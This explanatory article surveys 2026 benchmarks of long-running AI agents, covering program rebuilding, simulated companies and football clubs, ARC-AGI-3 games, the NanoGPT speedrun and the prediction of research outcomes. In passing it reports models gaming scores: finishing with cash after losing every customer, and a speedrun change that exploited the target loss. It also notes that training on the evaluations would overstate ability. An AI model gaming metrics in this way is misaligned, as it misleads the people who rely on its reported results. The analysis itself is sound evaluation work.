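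Dividing a long run's budget among several fresh attempts can help separate persistence from guessing. If the fresh attempts do as well as the long run, the benefit of the larger budget probably came from having more tries. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing the budget worked best for questions answered without tools and worst for tasks such as programming, where an agent can build on files it has already written. This suggests that long runs at such tasks involve more than lucky guesses.

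### Rebuilding whole programs in MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a coding benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, gives agents much more room. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its version against visible tests. According to Epoch AI, the new program must match the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average. The grader runs where the agent can't interfere with it and where the original program isn't available to copy from.

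Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, and a 90-minute limit would have ended the run after about a tenth of its time. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but they don't count as solutions because MirrorCode requires passing every test.

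When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The current leaderboard averages three attempts at each task, so a single lucky run doesn't determine the score. It allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, about a thousand times what the average run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench used. Its scores aren't comparable with the June ones because it leaves out the small programs and has different limits.

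Models have probably seen the source code of many of these programs in training. Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped, but models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised.

MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can organise a large piece of software and work on it for many hours. But it makes mistakes unusually easy to notice, and the agent never has to decide what the program should do, because it can always check the original program. A recent experiment at Anthropic left more decisions to the agent. An engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) for eight days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports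 that the result starts up on a laptop and has windows, file storage and a login screen. But operating systems are a familiar kind of software, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often such a run would succeed.

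## Simulated companies and unfamiliar games

Several benchmarks from 2026 have agents manage a simulated organisation, where feedback comes late and much of what matters is hidden. An agent rebuilding a program in MirrorCode can compare its work with the original at any time, but someone running a company has no such reference and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. In ARC-AGI-3, agents get no instructions and have to work out the goal themselves.

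### 500 days at a software company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers. The agent has 500 simulated days to build up as much cash as it can, but the run ends in bankruptcy if the balance falls below zero. It has 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising or negotiate with large clients, and 19 data tables to search (The Decoder, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*). It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations and complaints. Customers' satisfaction and willingness to pay also keep changing with the competition and the business cycle.

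Spending on development shows how long a decision can take to pay off. The agent can pay to improve the product for one group of customers. If it spends x dollars a day, quality for that group rises each day by roughly

0.0158 × ln(1 + x / 5,000).

At $6,000 a day the gain is 0.012 points, and doubling the spending raises it only to 0.019. A month at $6,000 a day uses $180,000, or 18% of the starting money, and brings in no revenue by itself. Existing customers decide whether to stay only on their monthly billing date, and each cancels if no plan offers the minimum quality they will accept at its price. New customers may come later still, as the product's reputation spreads. Meanwhile, a competitor may launch something better, which raises customers' standards and cancels part of the gain. On a $25 monthly plan, the company needs 7,200 extra payments to recover the $180,000, not counting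 the cost of serving those customers.

The spending will therefore look like a mistake for weeks to an agent that judges by its bank balance. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 but ended at $12.6 million. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less and protect its cash, and its best run ended with $71,000.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, only three of 14 models finished their best run with more than they started with. A later version of the paper covers 16 models and has very different figures:

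| | Best run at release | Best run in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million |
| Fixed rule, no language model | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

At release, the fixed rule beat every model except the top three, but in the later version it beats every model. The rule's result didn't change, so the difference probably comes from new runs, changes to the agents' setup, or parts of the simulator that the rule doesn't use. Each model's figure is the best of its three runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two.

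### What a fixed rule reveals

The rule sets its prices once, spends $6,000 a day on development and $750 on advertising for a single group of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It does no market research and ignores large clients. Fable 5 ranked first among the models but earned less than this simple rule, a result that a ranking of the models alone would leave out.

The result also raises a doubt about the benchmark, which Chen and colleagues built to test whether agents can gather information and adapt. The rule does almost none of either. The simulator may not reward adaptation much, or it may do so and the models adapt badly. Their rough upper bound of $2.2 billion suggests that much better strategies exist, but it assumes a company can win and keep customers in all 26 groups, which nobody has shown to be possible.

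The rule's designers had advantages that the models lacked. They tried 24 versions over the full 500 days and kept the best one, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) that the models later faced. The rule also uses the simulator's own table to pick the most effective advertising channel for its customers, which an agent has to work out from sales records. So the rule shows that a simple plan can do well, but not that a newcomer could easily find it. The agents' main difficulty may be learning what works, more than carrying out a complicated plan.

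A fairer test would choose the rule in some simulated worlds and try it in others. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this with newer models and a different simulator, in which eight companies compete for the same customers over 500 days. The researchers picked their rule in a separate search of 75 worlds. GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $117,000 on its starting $500,000, GPT-5.6 Sol gained $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max gained $8,000. The rule lost $47,000 but finished ahead of the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, which lost $314,000. Each average covers 24 runs, and the order stayed the same when the researchers averaged repeated runs in one of the worlds. The best models can therefore beat a simple rule at running a company, although most of those tested could not.

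### How much three runs can establish

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) gave 12 models $200,000 each to run a startup for one simulated year. The agent chooses contracts and assigns eight employees to them. About a third of the clients are traps. They pay well, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients to avoid.

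Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million. GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven of the 12 models finished with less money than they started with.

These averages come from three runs per model, which is too few to rank the top two. One of Opus 4.6's runs ended at $750,000, so the other two must have averaged $1.53 million. Even if those two were identical, the standard error of the average would be about $260,000, more than four times the gap between the models. If both models' results vary that much, and independently of each other, it would take about 450 runs of each to distinguish a $60,000 difference from chance. Opus 4.6's runs alone would cost nearly $39,000, at $86 each. Both models faced the same three random seeds, so comparing them seed by seed could reduce the number of runs needed, though three would probably still be too few.

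Three runs are enough to show large differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000 and went bankrupt twice, and its gap to Opus 4.6 is hard to attribute to luck. Survival is harder to judge, because a model that goes bankrupt 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of surviving three runs in a row. CEO-Bench's three runs are even weaker evidence of general performance because they all use one seed, so they show how much a model's results vary in a single simulated world.

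The logs are more informative than the small differences in money. Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a correct rule for checking whether it could meet a deadline, and another to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without checking any. He et al. treat this as a gap between reasoning and action. The benchmark's instructions may also be partly responsible, because they call for running several contracts at once when possible. Employees split their time between contracts, and 41% of Sonnet's failures came from having too few people on a job.

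YC-Bench also includes a simple policy for comparison, but it is weak. It always takes the best-paid contract on offer and never checks a client's record, so the trap clients can exploit it. A rule that dropped any client after two failures would be a stronger baseline.

### Rivals that respond

In Wang, Gao and colleagues' *FM-Bench* (2026), each model manages a football club for 20 simulated years. It buys players, negotiates contracts, invests in youth training and answers to a board that can fire it. In the solo version, the 15 rival clubs are run by scripts. In the Arena, 15 models and one script run clubs in the same league, so a player who signs for one club is unavailable to the others.

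Competition changed which strategies succeeded. In the solo version, the four best runs each ended with a long, unbroken streak of league titles. In the Arena, ten models won the title at least once, and the defending champion kept it in only 2 of 19 seasons because rivals bid for the leader's players. Kimi K2.6 came second in the solo version and ninth in the Arena, while DeepSeek V4 Pro went from ninth to third. Some of this movement may be luck, since the Arena results come from a single 20-year run. Wang and colleagues argue that one run is valid because every club starts with the same budget and makes sealed bids, which makes the contest fair but doesn't show which model would win a second run.

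CEO Arena also measures an agent's effect on other companies, which a solo test misses. Yan and colleagues put each model in the rule's place and compared the outcomes for all eight companies. With Sol in charge, the company earned $132,000 more than it had under the rule, but its rivals together lost $221,000. With GPT-6 Astra, the company earned $116,000 more and its rivals gained $350,000. A single firm might therefore prefer Sol, although Astra was better for the eight companies as a group.

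The fixed script does much worse in FM-Bench than in CEO-Bench. It averaged 17 points in the solo version, against 37 for the weakest model and 91 for the best, Fable 5. But FM-Bench uses a hand-written script, whereas CEO-Bench searched for a good configuration of its rule, and beating a baseline is more impressive when more work went into it.

FM-Bench also includes a reference script that can read hidden information, such as players' true ability, and it scored 96 points, near the top of the scale. The script completes every purchase with its first offer, while the typical model needs 30 offers per player and after 20 years still hasn't learned what sellers will accept. Claude Opus 4.8 noted that it ought to invest its idle cash but finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent, much as Sonnet 4.6 ignored its own rules in YC-Bench. Six people also played, and the board permanently fired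 four of them. The best of the six scored about the same as the model ranked 13th of 15. None had played the simulator before, so their scores are a baseline for beginners, not experienced managers.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each on a grid of coloured cells. An agent may be able to move, click or undo, but, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells it what the objects are, what the controls do or what completes a level. Later levels add rules to the ones it has already discovered. When the test launched in March 2026, Semafor reported that the makers presented it as a warning of AGI's arrival. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

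The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed when they first played. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

min(1.15, (h / a)²),

and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This makes it useless to press buttons at random until something works. In a 2025 preview, by contrast, the number of actions only broke ties, and an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Later levels count for more. *VISTA* (2026) adds that a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the 15% bonus can make up for a slow level but not for an unfinished one. A perfect score therefore doesn't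 require beating the baseline on every level.

The baseline has changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, with no bonus for beating it. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses the upper median of first attempts, which is more lenient. If the second-best player needed 70 actions and the upper-median player needed 100, a model that took 100 would score 49% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

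That change can't explain more than a small part of what happened next:

| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The last three scores are from November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. When Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, the test would be saturated by the end of the year, and it was. Small models still do badly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles that involve no exploration, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, so the games evidently require something those puzzles did not.

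### Ability, interface or scaffold

A low score on these games can come from the setup. Sol's score rose sharply once OpenAI preserved its reasoning between moves. OpenAI reports that Sol then completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replies that scaffolds built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed, but that general settings any customer can use are fair if the developer reports them and their cost. This is a sensible distinction, though Chollet accepts that different settings could make comparisons between developers less fair.

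The designers exclude special scaffolds because they want to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the scaffold. They cite a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Later scaffolds carry over much better. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won this year's competition with 72.56%. The competition uses hidden games, and entries run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). A system designed for this format can evidently cope with new games in it, which is a real achievement but little evidence of how it would do on problems that don't come as a grid with levels.

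The scoring rule also doesn't penalize thinking. *Tycho* (2026), a scaffold by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, can have a model write a program that simulates the game, check it against the game so far, and plan inside the simulation. GPT-5.6 completed all 183 public levels this way, using 45.3% as many actions as the human baseline. This is close to how a scientist would approach an unknown system, and it suits a world whose rules never change. Where every experiment costs money and the rules shift, a model can't rely on getting its simulation exactly right. Thinking costs money too. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $19,000, according to ARC Prize, or about $345 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test.

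Trouble perceiving the grids may explain some of the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the games in short strings of text, and people no longer solved them in fewer steps than models did. This is at most suggestive, because there were only five games and they only roughly matched the originals. It does fit the claim in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that scores depend on perception and not on planning. If that is right, part of the rise in scores since spring came from models reading grids better, and less of it came from better strategy.

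In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games, like real-world tasks, require models to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. Models can now do this in the games, but ARC Prize still doesn't consider them AGI. The rapid rise in scores was real progress by Chollet's standard, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 can't serve as the signal of AGI that some of the launch coverage described.

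### Does simulated strategy transfer?

A model can learn a simulator's rules by playing it often enough, even if the designers guard against simple exploits. In Vending-Bench, an earlier test about running a vending machine, a language model plays the supplier and may reward an agent for unrealistic promises, so Chen and colleagues mostly used fixed equations in CEO-Bench. FM-Bench's market raises its asking price after a rejected bid, which makes any one trick less effective when repeated. But a computer can calculate final cash automatically, so a developer could use it as the reward for training a model on many simulated companies. New random seeds would stop the model from memorising one world, but it could still learn the equations that all the worlds share.

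Some of the successful play in CEO-Bench suits the scoring better than it would suit a real business. The score counts only cash on the last day, so a company with no customers scores the same as a thriving one with the same bank balance. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation and Sol by day 420, yet both finished among the top three. Playing this way isn't cheating, and a good strategist should notice what the rules reward, but it would leave a real owner without a business. FM-Bench limits the problem by counting honours from every season and averaging the club's value over the last three seasons.

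CEO-Bench also reduces the product to a single quality score, because its designers found no reliable way to judge proposals for changing it. The agent decides how much to spend on development but not what to develop. Choosing what to develop is the part of running a business most like research taste, so a high score would be evidence only of long-horizon agency.

If these simulators measured a general skill at running organisations, models that do well in one should do well in another. Eleven models appear in both CEO-Bench's later results and the solo version of FM-Bench. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they matched and about 0 if they were unrelated, is only 0.18. Fable 5 comes first in both, but in one Opus 4.8 is third and Kimi K2.6 is ninth, while in the other Opus 4.8 is ninth and Kimi K2.6 is second. With so few models and runs, the true correlation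 could plausibly be as high as 0.7 or below zero. For now, success in one simulated organisation is weak evidence of success even in another simulated one. Evidence about real companies would need other tests, such as whether experienced managers outplay beginners in the same simulator, or whether the models that win there also do better with a real budget.

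## The NanoGPT speedrun as a test of research

A simulated company is only a stand-in for a real one, but some AI research is cheap enough that agents can attempt it directly. RE-Bench (2024) gave agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. Agents did better than experts on small budgets but worse on large ones, and METR (2026) points to the same pattern in PaperBench, a test from 2025. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes this pattern as typical of the field, finding that agents can match experts on short, well-defined tasks but fall short over longer periods.

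The winner of such a comparison depends on when it stops. Agents led early in RE-Bench and people led later, so an evaluator who stopped early would have concluded that agents were the better researchers. The time budget at which people overtake agents doesn't depend on when the evaluator stops, and it should rise as agents improve.

If an agent beats a person when each has $1,000 to spend, running the agent twice may not beat a person with $2,000. METR explains why with a model of apple-picking. An agent may strip the low branches faster than a person, but a second day under the same tree yields little if it can't reach any higher. People are slower at first, but they go on to find improvements that agents don't.

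### A contest with an exact score

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The rules fix the hardware (eight H100 graphics processors) and the source of the text. The model must reach a loss, or prediction error, of 3.28 on text it wasn't trained on. At that loss, predicting the next word fragment is about as uncertain as choosing among 27 equally likely ones (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Entrants can change the model's design, the low-level code, the training schedule and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training.

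Between May 2024 and April 2026, entrants set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April note, METR (2026) used Claude to sort the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and inventions a further 1.6 times. The share of records that were inventions rose from one in the first 20 to a third of the later ones. An agent that starts from a recent record therefore has few well-known tricks left to apply.

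Four of these records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, though one agent found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the code silently ignored a setting. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the people guided the agents or how many attempts failed, so METR ran its own agents.

### What people pay for 1%

To compare agents with people, METR needed to know how many hours of work human progress takes. It interviewed two of the most prolific entrants about six of their records, which together took 142 hours and gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Individual records varied widely. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%.

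METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. This gave 10 hours per 1%, but on the six records from the interviews the model's total was too low by a factor of 1.58. Scaling up gives about 16 hours, and at $150 an hour the cost is

16 × $150 = $2,400 per 1%,

which METR rounds to $2,500. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which by itself allows anything from about $1,600 to $3,900. The true figure may be higher still. One entrant reported roughly 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year, which comes to 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. METR's estimate leaves this time out, and also the work of researchers whose papers the entrants borrowed from.

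Most of the counted hours went into ideas that failed. For one record, an entrant spent about 20 of 25 hours exploring before finding anything promising. For another, an entrant tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. The two entrants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck. The $2,500 is therefore mostly the cost of finding out which ideas are good, and better research taste would lower it.

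One might expect the cost to rise as the easy ideas run out. METR uses a standard model of research in which speed A grows at the rate

R × A^(−β),

where R is research effort. If β were 1, doubling the speed would double the hours needed for the next 1%. In fact the cost stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which implies that β is close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, but it justifies treating the cost as constant over the few per cent that agents might gain.

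### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent by its expenditure horizon, the spending at which human and AI work buy the same gain. Let c be the human cost of a 1% gain and G(x) the percentage an agent gains by spending x dollars on its own running costs and on experiments. The horizon is the x at which

G(x) = x / c.

Suppose an agent gains 0.8% for its first $500 and has gained 1.2% by the time it has spent $3,000. A person at $2,500 per 1% would also gain 1.2% for $3,000, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. A laboratory would still do better to stop the agent early and hand over to a person. The first $500 bought what would have cost $2,000 in human work, but the next $2,500 bought only another 0.4%, which a person could have delivered for $1,000.

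If agents improve enough, the two curves will never cross, so there will be no horizon to report. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions. A single contest can't show that, but a rising horizon would be one sign of progress towards automation.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR started six models from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent had up to five days and $10,000, with continuous access to 32 graphics processors. METR had first tried a much older record, but Claude Opus 4.7 had memorized later improvements and applied them by name. No model showed any knowledge of the records after 78.

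The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly the gain from one or two human records. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again.

Such false gains are easy to produce because an agent keeps the fastest version it has seen and timings vary from run to run. The best time therefore falls even if no version is really faster. If single timings have a standard deviation of 0.3%, the fastest of 650 equally good versions, about as many as GPT-5.5 tried, will look about 0.9% faster than it is. METR told the agents to confirm promising versions with eight runs. It then ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, which makes the error in the average less than a sixth of the error in a single run.

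Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was inefficient. A cheaper setup wouldn't have helped much, because the gains levelled off. Even if Opus 4.8 had cost nothing to run, its horizon couldn't have been above $3,750, because a person could match its 1.5% gain for that amount.

The assumed cost of human work matters more:

| Human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
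|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the estimated cost of human work by a factor of 2.5, to $1,000 per 1% gain, shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27, because people then overtake it before it has found most of its gains. The lower estimate also puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. The $14,400 figure is above the spending limit, so it is an extrapolation. Since the human cost is so uncertain, the percentage gained is a more reliable way to compare these models than the horizon.

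METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer whether the agents' changes were good enough to adopt. The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but the accepted ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves a usable gain of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8, worth $2,250 of human work, and about 0.5% for GPT-5.5, worth $1,250.

The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster way of feeding text to the processors, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. Opus 4.8's main gain came from giving the last stage of training a larger share of the schedule. The maintainer described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models. Some changes exploited the target loss of 3.28. The maintainer rejected one as too brittle because it stopped updating part of the network once the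 loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

### Newer models

METR's July test left out the newest models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers several of them, using a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had up to about nine days and no internet access. They started with a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600.

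| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run | Share of human gain matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

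Fable 5 was still finding improvements long after the first day, as an agent would need to do to extend its expenditure horizon. Its lead over Opus 5 is less certain, because the two models were 35 steps apart after 24 hours, while two runs of the same model typically differed by 54. Fable's best run then went on three times as long.

These results don't translate into dollars of human work, and the 82% figure doesn't mean that Fable 5 can do 82% of what human researchers do. METR's agents started from a recent record and had to find something new, whereas Prime Intellect's started well behind the best human method. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled techniques already in the literature.

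The models mostly had the same good ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or counted a crash in their own code as a failure of the idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Some models also discovered that rerunning the same program with the same random seed gave slightly different losses. Because this variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, they could compare two methods on one seed and detect small differences with little compute.

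In one case, Kimi K3 showed good judgement about evidence. It designed a mathematically cleaner version of one step in the optimizer and confirmed on paper that it was far more accurate. But a real training run using that version came out slightly worse, so the model dropped it.

A similar contest for training image classifiers also suggests that newer models have better ideas. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced its own innovations.

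METR (2026) and OpenAI have since used versions of the speedrun to test models before release, METR on Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives developers a reason to train models on the speedrun, which would make the models look better at research than they are. When METR introduced the expenditure horizon, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it trained models this way.

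### When agents have to choose the measure

Entrants to the speedrun can check their time whenever they like. In FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, agents have to devise their own experiments and measures of progress. They get 12 hours on each of 25 open research problems, with H100 processors and collections of papers and data. One problem is to train a language model without backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust its parameters. The resulting model or method is graded on a test that the agents haven't seen.

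A poor choice of measure can ruin such a project. An agent that tests its method on text that is too easy might spend ten hours improving the method and find nothing wrong, then fail the final test. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score of five models, 0.523, and that no model reached the high-performance level on any problem. Without scores from researchers given the same 12 hours, it is hard to tell whether the agents did badly or the bar is very high.

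Another approach is to keep the visible score but examine how agents reach it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 optimisation tasks, with three runs at each. They scored three parts of the process from 0 to 1:

- Solution framing measures how quickly the agent's choice of direction leads to a good result.
- Execution measures how reliably its changes run and give correct output.
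- Feedback control measures whether it keeps its best results and recovers from changes that make things worse.

Execution scores were high, from 0.88 to 0.97, but framing scores were only 0.47 to 0.61. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same final score and the same framing score, but GPT-5.5 was better at execution and Gemini at feedback control. Improving the two models would therefore require different work, which the final scores alone wouldn't show.

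The framing measure doesn't separate taste from memory. It depends on how early the score rises, so a model that recalls a standard trick does as well as one that works out what to try. Li and colleagues therefore also had language models review each model's best solution to each task for novelty. Only three of 252 qualified as new approaches. That supports their description of current agents as engineering optimisers, though the agents were asked for better scores, not new methods, and good human engineers often manage with established techniques too.

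### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares people alone with agents alone, but researchers usually work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All of them tried to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

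The speedup is relative to an older assistant, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. It also counts only active human time. If experiments take a day to run, halving the hours a person spends on them may barely produce the result sooner. The design is still useful because everyone does the same task, which removes a large source of variation. Repeating it with each new model would show whether assistance is improving on longer projects as well.

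### What a score captures of taste

The speedrun rewards two parts of research taste, having good ideas and choosing among them. Late in the contest, an entrant has to think of something that 38 contributors have missed, and each experiment on a bad idea uses some of the budget. An agent that chooses better will reach the same gain for less money. An agent could also reach it by trying hundreds of variations, so it helps to compare models after the same number of experiments. When Prime Intellect compared them this way, the ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the best models were choosing or interpreting their experiments better, not just running more of them.

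A speedrun time doesn't show how useful an idea is on other models. The optimizer Muon, which first appeared in the speedrun's third record, has since been used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The leaderboard records only the time Muon saved on one small model, so a setting that works only for that model and a loss of 3.28 would rank just as high if it saved as much time. Evaluators could retest each improvement on larger models, which would be expensive, or, as METR did, ask an expert which ideas are likely to carry over.

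The speedrun also doesn't test the choice of problem. Its founders decided that training a small model quickly was worth working on, and they chose how to measure success. A researcher free to choose the problem might reasonably decide that another 1% improvement isn't worth the effort. Agents have no score to guide them when they answer an open research question, and in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expert reviewers rejected both of the papers that agents produced.

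## Choosing between research ideas

When an agent fails at an open research question, it may have chosen a bad idea or carried out a good one badly. Several benchmarks separate the two by having a model predict which of two or more research ideas will turn out better, without running any experiments. These tests measure only the ability to judge ideas, which is one part of research taste, and they cost far less than having an agent do the research.

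The main difficulty is knowing which idea was better. Some benchmarks take the answer from completed experiments, and others from people such as expert reviewers or journal editors. Experimental results are harder to dispute, but they only show which idea did better on a particular measure. Experts can also consider whether the question was worth asking, though they may be wrong.

Many of these tests present each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, because language models often favour an option because of its position. The model gets credit only if it picks the better idea both times. A model that picks at random each time therefore scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first option scores 0%. But a model that always picks the longer idea scores about 50%, if length is unrelated to quality. A rise from 25% to 50% can therefore come from more consistent answers alone, and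 only a score above 50% is clear evidence of judgement.

### Ideas that somebody has already tested

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,585 test questions built from AI conference papers. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and the model predicts which one wins on more benchmarks. Both results come from the same paper, which avoids unfair comparisons between laboratories. At least one of the two methods came out after the models' training data ended. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could search the earlier literature. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, but after fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs it scored 77%.

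Experts found the task hard too. Wen and colleagues gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers who work on language models, with five judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The sample is small, and the 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 34% to 64% for the experts and from about 50% to 78% for the system. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement, whereas a researcher choosing a project for the next six months would think for longer and ask colleagues.

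Published papers are a poor sample of the ideas researchers have to choose between, because authors rarely write up their failures. Most of the ideas people tried in the NanoGPT speedrun failed, for example, and a dataset built from papers would probably contain only the few that worked. Papers also tend to present a new method that beats older ones, so a model could score well just by guessing which idea is newer.

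Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts. Their system was about as accurate when the older method had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to favour them. It scored 63.6%, well below 77%, on unpublished projects from a set of 35 ideas that researchers had carried out for another study. This result is the best guide to how the system would do in real use, though the set is very small.

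In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, where many papers report results on the same benchmark. After fine-tuning, a small model with 8 billion parameters picked the better-performing idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. It was right on 71% of the pairs where the two ideas were about one standard deviation apart, and on about 85% where the gap was larger. However, the training and test pairs come from the same years, so the model did not have to predict results from after its training period. On the pairs with the largest gaps, nearly all the trained models also leaned towards newer ideas.

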